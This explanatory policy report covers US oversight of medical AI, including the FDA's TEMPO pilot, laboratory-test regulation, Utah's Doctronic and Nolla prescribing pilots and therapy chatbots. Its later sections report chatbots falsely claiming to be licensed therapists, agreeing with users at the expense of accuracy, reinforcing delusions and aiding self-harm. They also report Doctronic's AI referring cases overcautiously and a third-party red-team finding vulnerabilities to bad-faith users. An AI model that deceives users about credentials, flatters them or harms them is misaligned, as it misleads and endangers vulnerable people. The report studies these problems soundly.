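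Pairing tolerance with data has support in industry. ATA Action, a telehealth advocacy group, asked for joint federal and state sandboxes in its comments on an FDA discussion paper about generative AI devices, according to Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*. Utah is already piloting AI prescription renewals.

### Can TEMPO's data show that a device helps?

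Suppose 1,000 people with prediabetes use a device for a year, and 50% end the year with normal blood sugar. Some would have improved without it. People tend to join after a bad reading, and the next reading is often better even if nothing has changed, an effect called regression to the mean. Those who sign up may also be more motivated than average to lose weight. If 40% would have reached normal levels anyway, the device accounts for 10 percentage points, and nobody can work that out from the users' data alone.

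In its published terms, the FDA asks for performance goals but not for a control group, which the payment scheme supplies. According to *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a small share of people who try to enrol may be randomly assigned to a control group and keep their usual care. McDermott+'s *ACCESS arrives* puts that share at 10% initially and says that people in the control group cannot join for 12 months. Random assignment controls for regression to the mean and for motivation, since both groups tried to enrol.

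But the experiment tests the payment scheme. CMS's *ACCESS Model Request for Applications* states that the experiment aims to find out whether paying for outcomes reduces spending while preserving or improving the quality of care. Patients in the scheme may get a device, coaching and more frequent contact with clinicians, and the comparison with the control group measures the combined effect. If the combination works, the results would not show how much Dexcom's software contributed.

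Medicare's bills will show how much care the control group used, but not its blood sugar levels. To compare those, CMS would need laboratory results for patients whom no participating organisation is treating.

The split also limits what a study of one device could detect. If 900 people use the device and 100 do not, and 50% and 40% of them reach normal blood sugar, the 95% margin of error on the 10-point difference is

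1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 900 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.10, or 10 points

So an improvement of that size would be barely distinguishable from chance. With 500 people in each group, the margin would be about 6 points. CMS can pool patients across many organisations to test the scheme, but that does not help to evaluate a single device.

The payments give organisations a reason to get results. In an example from Milliman's *CMMI ACCESS model for providers, life science, ACOs*, an organisation where 30% of patients meet their targets, against a threshold of 50%, receives 60% of the full payment. It can earn more by treating patients better or by enrolling patients who are likely to do well. The control group protects CMS's own evaluation against selective enrolment, but a manufacturer's report on its users would look better if it enrolled people this way.

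Even flawed outcome data from TEMPO would be better than what the FDA normally gets. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reports a study that found only three of more than 1,300 cleared AI devices had been evaluated for their effect on patient outcomes. For a 510(k), a company has to show that its device resembles an older one, which it can do without following any patients for a year. The FDA could get much better data from TEMPO by having a participating clinic offer the same coaching to every patient and randomly assign the device to half of them. TEMPO can take up to about ten firms in each area and only one had been named by July, so the FDA has time to require this of the rest.

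### Laboratory tests: tolerated since 1976

A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses itself, rather than buying a kit. Congress gave the FDA its present powers over medical devices in 1976. The agency enforced its requirements against makers of test kits but not against laboratories that made their own tests. Most of these tests were simple, and hospital laboratories ran many of them for their own patients or for rare conditions that no kit covered. The FDA did not state publicly that it regarded these tests as devices until the 1990s. Laboratories replied that they were performing a medical service.

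In 1988 Congress strengthened a separate system of laboratory inspections. Medicare officials check a laboratory's staff, procedures and accuracy, but they don't check, before a test is used, whether its results predict anything about a patient's health. That gap mattered more as tests became more complicated. In 2004 a Californian company, Genomic Health, began selling Oncotype DX without needing FDA permission. The test measures 21 genes in a breast tumour and uses a formula to score the risk that the cancer will return. Doctors across the country sent samples to the company's one laboratory and used the score to help decide on chemotherapy.

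The FDA tried to bring such tests under its rules in September 2006, with draft guidance on what it called in vitro diagnostic multivariate index assays. These assays used a formula to combine several variables into a result for one patient that the doctor could not derive or verify independently. The fourth criterion for clinical software, which Congress wrote ten years later, reflects the same concern. Laboratories objected, and many argued that the agency could not create such obligations through guidance. The FDA revised the draft in 2007 but never finalised it. A competitor, Agendia, had obtained FDA clearance early in 2007 for MammaPrint, its own gene test for breast cancer.

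A broader proposal in 2014 to phase in oversight met the same resistance, and the FDA shelved it after the 2016 election. In 2015 the agency had published 20 case studies of tests that had harmed patients or could have. These were strong evidence that bad tests existed, but the FDA could not say how common they were, because laboratories did not have to register their tests or report failures. The coronavirus pandemic offered a rare chance to measure the share of tests with problems, because laboratories had to apply for emergency authorisation of their Covid-19 tests. The FDA reported finding design or validation problems in 82 of the first 125 applications. Those were hurried tests for a new virus, so the share may be lower in normal times. Laboratories blamed the authorisation requirement for delaying testing when it was most urgent.

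Congress considered a bill to create a new system for all diagnostic tests but left it out of its year-end legislation in 2022. The FDA then acted alone and published a final rule on 6 May 2024 that would have phased out its policy of non-enforcement for laboratory tests over four years.

### How reliance built up

By then the FDA estimated that there were about 80,000 laboratory-developed tests. Hospitals had organised care around them, insurers and Medicare paid for them, and investors had financed companies whose main product was a single test. Each year without enforcement made a rule more expensive for laboratories and more frightening for patients, who might lose a test that had no substitute.

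The agency conceded much of this in the rule itself. It planned not to enforce premarket review or most quality requirements against tests already on sale when it published the rule, unless laboratories changed them significantly. Most of the tests that had caused the concern would therefore have escaped review, while new competitors would have needed permission. But the FDA did not have the staff to review tens of thousands of existing tests at once.

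Laboratory associations sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas, Sean Jordan, struck down the whole rule. He held that a device is a physical product, while a laboratory-developed test is a service that professionals perform. The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it removed the rule from its regulations.

Delay had weakened the FDA's legal position as well as its political one. Courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute until June 2024, when the Supreme Court ended that practice, less than two months after the FDA published its rule on laboratory tests. Courts still give some weight to a reading that an agency adopted early and applied consistently, but the FDA had announced its reading years after the statute and then rarely applied it. If the FDA had finalized its 2006 guidance as a binding rule, it would have faced a more deferential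 legal standard and had fewer laboratory tests to regulate.

The judgment does not obviously threaten the FDA's authority over software. In 2016 Congress excluded certain kinds of software from the definition of a device, which would have been pointless unless other software was covered. But a developer who relies on the January guidance for 20 years could raise the same practical objections as the laboratories.

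### Wu, Cortez and the use of informal rules

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, made the best-known case for governing new technology informally in a 2011 essay, *Agency Threats*. By threats he means the non-binding warning letters, speeches, policy statements and guidance that an agency uses to tell an industry what it will not accept. Many scholars distrust these methods because an agency can use them to avoid public consultation and court review. Wu argues that they suit a rapidly changing industry, because an agency that makes a formal rule too early may write mistaken assumptions into law, whereas a threat is quick to issue and easy to correct.

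Nathan Cortez, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, replied in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* in 2014, using the FDA's record on software. The agency drafted a general software policy in the late 1980s, never finalised it, and withdrew it in 2005 because the products had outgrown it. It continued to handle software through scattered guidance and individual decisions. Cortez argues that when an agency starts tentatively, its weak approach can become permanent as the industry grows and learns to resist anything firmer. He accepts that informal methods can be useful temporarily, as a step towards binding law. He suggests that an agency that fears making a mistake can write a rule with an expiry date or experiment with how it enforces one.

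Whoop's case gives some support to both views. The FDA changed its mind within six months, which it could hardly have done with a formal rule, and Gonzalez and Newberger think its original position was legally weak. This is the kind of easy correction Wu had in mind. But the change was not prompted by evidence that wrist bands measure blood pressure accurately, and the FDA published none with the guidance. Informal threats also work only if firms expect the agency to carry them out, and other companies have now seen Whoop defy a warning letter and keep its product.

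The laboratory tests support Cortez more strongly. Fast change may have justified caution about genetic tests in 2006, but it cannot explain why the agency took another 18 years to finish a rule. Wu's argument includes no test for when an industry is stable enough for binding law, and an agency under pressure can always point to some new development as a reason to wait.

TEMPO comes closer to what Cortez recommends because the FDA expects each firm to apply for authorisation, although it has set no common deadline. The January guidance on doctors' software has no such step. The FDA could add one by letting its enforcement discretion for software that gives a single recommendation lapse after three years unless developers report how often doctors overrode the software and how often they were right to do so.

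## Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions, a task that Utah law reserves for licensed professionals. The system belongs to Doctronic, a telehealth company that already ran a free health chatbot and sold video visits with doctors for $39. When Utah promises not to enforce a rule against an AI company, the promise expires within 12 months unless the state extends it. The FDA set no end date when it decided to tolerate software that gives doctors a single recommendation.

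### Setting aside a rule for one firm

Utah's Legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to study how people use AI and recommend changes to state law. The Office can also sign a regulatory mitigation agreement, in which the state promises not to enforce named state rules against a specific product from one company. The agency that regulates the field must also sign, according to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Office may grant up to two 12-month extensions and can end an agreement at any time for any reason. Before signing, a company gives the Office a working version of the product to test and attack, according to the Office's *Regulatory Relief Process*.

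The agreement resembles a no-action letter, but a statute authorises it in advance, as with an exemption. The agreement covers only state rules, so federal agencies and injured patients can still take legal action against the company.

As with the CFPB's letters, the agreement does not count as an endorsement, and the company may not advertise it without permission. The state itself, however, promoted the pilot on 6 January in a press release titled *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

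### What the agreement covers

The parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. In it, the state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce three sets of rules:

- the ban on practising without a licence, where Doctronic's AI authorises a renewal
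- parts of the telehealth law, provided that the AI follows the procedures in the company's proposal
- the rules on professional conduct, for a doctor who relies on the AI, serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient

Nothing else on Doctronic's website benefits from the waiver.

To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The software checks that the names match and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national database of dispensing records. It then asks whether the drug is working, what side effects the patient has noticed, what else they take, and whether their health or allergies have changed. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The software may not prescribe a new drug or change a dose, and patients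 and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point.

The original list had 192 drugs, including common treatments for blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives and vitamins. It left out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The Office later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and a headache medicine containing butalbital, leaving 190.

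### From approving every renewal to checking a sample

The agreement reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI sends renewals directly and doctors review every one afterwards. After that, doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The agreement lists measures for judging each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. The Office has since tightened the requirements for moving to phase two. Each group of drugs now advances separately, once it has 250 prescriptions and the Office's approval. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, the total is 2,250 prescriptions. This change is sensible, since the Office would learn little about blood thinners from 250 successful renewals of allergy tablets.

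Doctronic must report monthly on how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, and what complaints the company received. It must also report any harm to a patient "of which Participant becomes aware". The agreement does not require the company to check on patients later, so a patient who goes to hospital and never connects the visit with the renewal would probably not appear in the reports.

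### Who is liable

The agreement preserves an injured patient's right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In a memo of 6 May 2026, four months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The Office now prohibits companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to insure against AI-related malpractice or cover the cost themselves.

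It is less clear who would be responsible for a mistake. Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, and the Office assures the public that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". But the Division has promised not to enforce conduct rules against a named prescriber who relies on the AI and has no contact with the patient, which is hard to reconcile with that assurance. A patient could still sue the doctor, but a court would have to decide what care a doctor owes a patient whose prescription they never saw. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford University, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts have not worked out the company's responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

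### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed these decisions, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. In total, one or the other approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Of the cases that the AI passed on, doctors thought 69% needed a doctor and that the AI had been overly cautious in the rest.

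Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small, and neither its article nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* includes the number of cases. The table applies the percentages to a hypothetical 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
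| AI recommended renewal, neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| AI passed the case on, doctor thought this was right | 193 |
| AI passed the case on, doctor thought this was overcautious | 87 |

The missing number determines how precise the 91% agreement rate is. If the AI recommended only 100 renewals, the true rate could plausibly be between about 84% and 95%. With 1,000, the range would be about 89% to 93%.

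The 97% figure also favors the AI because a second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned. If a second doctor had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first approved, and had questioned 5% of them, both doctors would have approved 622 of the 720 recommendations, or 86%. In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the Medical Licensing Board, the state reported that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. To test that properly, two doctors would need to judge the same cases independently, including those that neither questioned.

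The doctors also worked from the information the AI had gathered. They could see that a blood test was missing, but not that a patient had forgotten to mention a stomach ulcer. An outside doctor who interviewed a sample of the same patients from scratch would catch such omissions. Doctronic could also hide the AI's recommendation from reviewers in half the cases, to see whether it influences them.

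Without a control group, nobody can say whether 22 doubtful renewals per 1,000 is good or bad. Busy clinics often approve renewal requests in batches with little individual review, and the pilot did not measure how often their doctors make the same mistakes. There are also no outcome data, although the state promised in January to track whether patients take their medicine, what happens to their health, and what it costs. About three months into the pilot, the Office wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits and had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

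Such benefits could be large. Researchers have linked failure to take medicine as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. But his figure includes cost, and easier renewals do not make drugs affordable.

The 87 overcautious referrals delay patients for no benefit, and Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Approving more would probably also let through some of the 193 cases that did need a doctor, since the AI can't tell the two groups apart perfectly. The measured agreement rates apply to the cautious version, so the company would have to measure them again after changing it. The Office has written that it welcomes overcaution in a new system and is in no hurry to reduce it.

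### No serious incidents, in how many patients?

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incident to the Office. Doctronic had rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate" in any case where its AI and its doctors disagreed.

If this record covered 250 patients, the original size of phase one, the true rate of serious incidents could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three (3 ÷ 250). Even if all 1,250 patients in the first two phases had no serious incident, that would rule out only rates above about one in 400. To show that fewer than one renewal in 10,000 leads to serious harm, Doctronic would need about 30,000 renewals without any such harm.

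Those limits assume that the Office hears about every incident. If it hears about one in ten, the limit for 250 patients rises from 1.2% to 12%. Doctors also approved every renewal in this period, so the record reflects the AI and the doctors together and can't show what would have happened without the doctors. The safety monitors in Tesla's robotaxis create the same problem.

### The licensing board asks for a suspension

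Doctronic wrote in its proposal that the pilot would let the state medical board learn from it, and promised to share performance results with the board. But Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the Utah Medical Licensing Board, said he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions* (2026).

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In its letter, the board (2026) argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and ask whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without that check may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Smith was particularly worried about blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops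 an ulcer.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They invited the board to review the data and future proposals. In a footnote, they also suggested that board members had sidestepped the state's open meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting.

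The state was right that a suspension would have done little for patients at that point, because the AI could not send a prescription without a doctor's approval. But that argument no longer applies once phase two begins, and the medical board was mainly concerned about renewals without a doctor and about not having been consulted. A company that needs a state's permission is less able than Uber was to launch before officials can decide, but in this case a state office did something similar to its own medical board.

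### Should the AI have to see the patient's records?

Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not a recent kidney test, a pregnancy, or a specialist's note telling the patient to stop taking a drug. In its May memo, the Office considered three ways of handling these gaps.

- Under a strict rule, the AI could renew only if it obtained the patient's health record or the patient agreed to a free video visit with a Doctronic doctor.
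- Under a softer rule, Doctronic would recommend one of those steps on the patient's first or second visit and record the reason if the patient declined.
- The Office could also leave the pilot as it was.

The Office recommended the softer rule. It argued that many ordinary renewals happen without a full record, for example when a Utah pharmacist gives an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own file. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might shut out the people the pilot could help most.

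The Office conceded that this comparison has a weakness, because an emergency refill is only a stopgap, while the AI renews drugs for chronic disease, where changes over time matter most. The access argument also seems overstated, because the strict rule would have let people without a record qualify through a free video visit. The visit would take some of the patient's time, and Doctronic would have to pay a doctor, a modest expense for a company that already runs a video service.

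The memo is also inconsistent about the drug list. The Office defended the softer rule partly by saying that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. A few pages later, it proposed requiring laboratory results before the AI renews blood thinners, and a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal of chlorthalidone, a diuretic. For the blood thinners, it also proposed questions about bleeding before every renewal, a doctor's visit at about 90 days and a doctor's review twice a year after that. It also proposed banning automatic renewal of short courses of steroids.

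These are good safeguards, and they address many of Smith's complaints. The Office proposed them because members of the medical and pharmacy boards had publicly criticised the drug list. The state could have got the same advice from the boards before the launch.

### Attacks on the system, and criticism from Stanford

A third party also red-teamed the system, deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and found potential vulnerabilities when users act in bad faith. The Office published this finding only in general terms. It judged that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. The risk from people seeking drugs to abuse is probably low, since the list contains few they would want. But patients who misremember a doctor's instructions can give the AI the same false information as those who lie.

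In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Mello argued that the pilot deserved serious analysis instead of outright dismissal. Many people struggle to see a doctor, and doctors handle emailed renewal requests without pay. According to Stanford Law School's summary of the article, her objections concerned the evidence and the safeguards.

- The state had little evidence of how the system performed before it approved the launch.
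- It had no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's own findings.
- Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability.
- Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks, and automatic renewals may remove that opportunity.

The first objection is strong because the study Doctronic cited in its proposal tested the diagnosis of new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a blood pressure drug. In that study, conducted by Doctronic's own staff, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of 500 urgent-care video visits. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

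The state has since addressed some of Mello's other points. It published the May results, revised the liability terms, and arranged an independent review of Doctronic's data. It also added Mello to its advisory group on AI in healthcare and set up a joint working group with the licensing board, which now discusses new proposals before the state approves them. The loss of routine visits is harder to fix. Pavelle says many users return almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription, which is convenient but may give them less reason to see their own doctor. The agreement limits how many times a patient can renew a drug before seeing a clinician, but a video visit counts.

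### From renewals to first prescriptions

Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes or extends an accepted system with less scrutiny than it faced at first. By October 2026 the state had about 40 new proposals to evaluate and had approved three more health pilots, which it announced alongside outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises for women. Nolla Health's AI goes further by diagnosing acne and issuing a first prescription.

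ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the three stages of Nolla's pilot. Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review them afterwards for the next 500, and then check a sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. The AI can prescribe only creams and other skin treatments, and must turn away minors, pregnant or breastfeeding women and people with severe acne.

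Doctronic was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare reported on it seven months after the launch. The state therefore approved first prescriptions with little or no evidence from renewals that a doctor had not checked in advance. The risk depends on the drug as well as the task. A wrong acne cream usually does less damage than a wrongly renewed blood thinner, and its effects are easier to undo. The Office says it judges pilots by those two considerations. But Nolla's AI has to make its own diagnosis, while an AI that renews a prescription starts from a human doctor's.

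The new pilot has clearer tests than Doctronic's did. In the first stage, two doctors independently review each prescription. To move to the second stage, the AI must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a hard stop, a condition such as pregnancy that rules out treatment. Doctronic's AI would fail the 95% test if only its 91% agreement with the first doctor counted, but pass on the combined figure of 97%, so the result depends on how the Office counts disagreement between doctors.

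The number of patients also limits what the tests can prove. If doctors agreed with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. A perfect record on hard stops may be even weaker evidence. If ten of those 100 patients had a condition that should stop treatment and the AI caught all ten, it could still miss up to a quarter of such cases (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The Office could learn more by also testing the AI on several hundred simulated patients who should be turned away.

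Doctronic's 12-month term ran until October 2026. The Office had written that any continuation would require a new decision, so the end of the term is a natural point for it to demand the missing case numbers and outcome data. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the Office has also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, among others, to test tools and report back.

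Other states are acting without waiting for Utah's results. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many of the bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale.

### The mental-health chatbot law

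Utah has already followed an agreement with a statute once, on mental health. Its first regulatory mitigation agreement, signed on 2 December 2024, was with ElizaChat, which makes a wellness app for teenage students. The state gave the company 30 days to correct any conversation that strayed into therapy requiring a licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. The company also had to pass severe cases to trusted adults.

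In 2025 the Legislature passed H.B. 452, a law on mental health chatbots, with the Office's support. The law restricts what these chatbots may do with users' personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI. The Office says the law also gave companies a defined way to offer these products in Utah.

A regulatory sandbox is supposed to work this way, with a special arrangement for one company followed by a rule for all. But the Legislature acted within months of the ElizaChat agreement, too soon for much evidence on whether the app helped or harmed teenagers. The Office may have contributed knowledge of where the licensing rules were unclear, which it can gain by negotiating with a company before anyone uses the product. Disclosure and privacy rules can be justified with little outcome data, but a permanent law on AI prescribing would need much more. The Office is still considering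 what form such a law could take, including supervision by a doctor, a licence modelled on medical training, or a framework like that for clinical trials.

### What federal law leaves open

A state can waive only its own rules. The Office accepts that its agreements do not affect the FDA's authority over medical devices, and Doctronic's agreement makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs.

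Whether Doctronic's AI counts as a medical device may depend on the phase of the pilot. While a doctor approves every renewal, Doctronic can argue that the AI is decision support that a professional reviews, and therefore not a medical device. That argument becomes much weaker in phase two, when the AI sends prescriptions to pharmacies before any doctor has looked at them. Doctronic's executives consider the system part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate.

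Federal law also limits who may prescribe. To comply, Utah puts a licensed doctor's name on each prescription, but nobody has established whether that is enough when the doctor has not seen the case. Writing about Nolla in ASCO AI in Oncology, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether its system is a device that needs FDA review and whether an AI may prescribe at all.

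The FDA could settle the device question but has shown little interest in doing so. A spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for the FDA's permission.

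## Chatbots used as therapists and doctors without approval

Doctronic needed a waiver from Utah before its AI could renew a prescription. Far more people take their medical questions to general chatbots, whose makers have never asked a health authority to approve them for that use. People began consulting ChatGPT as they would a doctor without anyone having to market it as one.

In January 2026 OpenAI reported that 40 million people a day used its chatbot ChatGPT for health questions (Axios, *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care*, 2026). According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says 40 million people use ChatGPT for healthcare every day*, 200 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users asked about health at least once a week. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* adds that three in five US adults said in an OpenAI survey that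 they had used AI for their health in the past three months. Of those, 55% had checked symptoms and 44% had asked about treatment options. OpenAI published the figures alongside policy proposals, so it had a reason to choose impressive ones.

Use for emotional support is harder to count because people may not describe it that way. In a study that MedTech Dive cites, nearly a quarter of people who use large language models, the technology behind these chatbots, said they had used one for mental health. All these figures count people who asked, and don't measure what happened to them afterwards.

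### How a product stays outside the device rules

The FDA's device rules depend largely on what a maker intends its product to do, and a company that sells a general-purpose assistant makes no claim to treat depression, even if millions of depressed people use it. The FDA has shown no interest in applying the rules to general chatbots. Its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that when the committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, the chair opened by excluding broadly available tools from the discussion.

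Other companies sell emotional-support chatbots as wellness products, the category that the FDA widened for wearables in January 2026. Slingshot AI does this with its app Ash. The company's psychologist, Thomas Hull, told the committee that Ash repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose them and that they should combine it with professional care. He asked the committee to affirm that such products are low-risk.

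Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research centre, answered that the distinction between wellness and treatment is flawed because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. This objection is stronger for chatbots than it was for Whoop's wristband. A blood-pressure reading has the same function every night, but someone who starts by chatting about poor sleep may be writing about suicide a month later, in the same app under the same label.

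A chatbot can also make claims that its maker never did. William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the committee that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. The FDA has not said whether a chatbot's statements count as evidence of its maker's intentions.

### Woebot sought authorisation and closed

Woebot Health launched a therapy chatbot on Facebook Messenger in 2017. It used scripts instead of a generative model to lead people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. In 2021 the FDA gave the company's product for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, which offers closer contact with agency staff during development but does not permit sale. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported that the company would retire its app on 30 June 2025.

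The founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation, according to Aguilar (2025). The company already faced this problem under the older rules for its scripted product, before it tried to work out how to add generative AI, so unclear rules for new technology cannot be the whole explanation.

The app had been available for eight years without authorisation, so the company's difficulty was probably commercial. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, told the committee that insurers and other payers favour prescription products the FDA has cleared and do not yet cover standalone conversational tools. A company that wants these payers to cover its treatment therefore needs authorisation, whereas a general chatbot does not because it earns its money from subscriptions.

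There is some evidence that unclear rules drive out the firms most willing to be tested. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device makers, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig" and that many companies are staying with products that don't trigger the device rules until the FDA explains what it wants.

But the FDA does clear some apps. In July 2026 it cleared Motivista, a prescription app for certain symptoms of schizophrenia that does not hold conversations, according to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), which was published by an app maker. Joe Braidwood closed his AI therapy platform, Yara, for a different reason. He had concluded that it was too dangerous, according to *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025).

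The larger problem seems to be that a company's claims determine how much it must spend on proof. A firm has to run trials if it says its chatbot treats depression, but it can offer a chatbot that talks about depression without running any if it makes no such claim. Clearer rules would not remove that difference. The FDA could reduce it by making proof cheaper for firms that seek authorisation, or by placing some requirements on firms that don't.

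TEMPO is a pilot in which the FDA tolerates selected devices while their makers collect data. MedTech Dive reports that the mental-health companies Limbic and SonderMind joined, bringing the number of participants to four. Limbic's AI voice agent gives cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone, with a clinician responsible for each patient. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* puts the potential market at 34 million people on Medicare. The pilot came five months too late for Woebot, whose product for postpartum depression would not have suited a scheme for Medicare patients.

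### What trials of therapy chatbots found

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built. In 2025 Heinz and colleagues reported on 210 adults with clinically significant depression or anxiety, or a raised risk of an eating disorder, who were randomly assigned to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Symptoms improved more among the users (Cheng, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*). On a 27-point depression scale, scores fell by an average of 6.1 points among users with depression and 2.6 among those waiting.

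Part of the 3.5-point difference may come from expectations, because people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, while people given a new chatbot may expect to feel better. For this reason, the FDA's advisers asked for stronger comparisons than a waiting list.

Therabot also had human supervision. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work, told the committee that staff monitored all messages in near real time and stepped in when needed. The trial's results therefore reflect the chatbot and its supervisors together, as Utah's first results reflected Doctronic and its doctors. Jacobson's team had earlier trained models on online peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, but those models gave unsafe or ineffective replies. The team then had experts write the training conversations by hand. General chatbots such as ChatGPT have neither that training nor those staff, so the trial's results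 cannot be assumed to apply to them.

Later results are mixed. According to *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, an article by the consultancy Innolitics, Limbic published a randomised, double-blind evaluation of its therapy agents in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, and the public record does not show what evidence the FDA reviewed. In November, *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reported a null result for women during and after pregnancy. Woebot Health had reported that depression scores fell in its six-week randomised trial after childbirth. These two findings may not conflict, since the products differ, but they are a reason not to treat "therapy chatbots" as a single treatment.

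### Tests of general chatbots go out of date

Researchers have mostly studied general chatbots by sending them prompts and grading the replies. Agnew and Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas, told the FDA's committee that models could reinforce delusions and give dangerous guidance, including help with self-harm. They found the replies to prompts about delusions and suicide particularly unsafe. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, attributed such failures to models' tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy and to express high confidence even when a question has no possible answer.

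Those findings date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have replaced many of the models since, so the old failure rates can't be assumed to apply to current chatbots. OpenAI says its GPT-5 models are more likely to ask follow-up questions, look up recent research and hedge, according to Axios. That description doesn't provide a new failure rate, because a model can ask more questions and still miss the most important one.

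Tests with graded prompts may also miss problems that develop over time. A model that answers a single alarming message well might respond differently after weeks of agreeing with the user about everything else. Several of the families who have sued chatbot makers describe a relative's long attachment of this kind to a chatbot.

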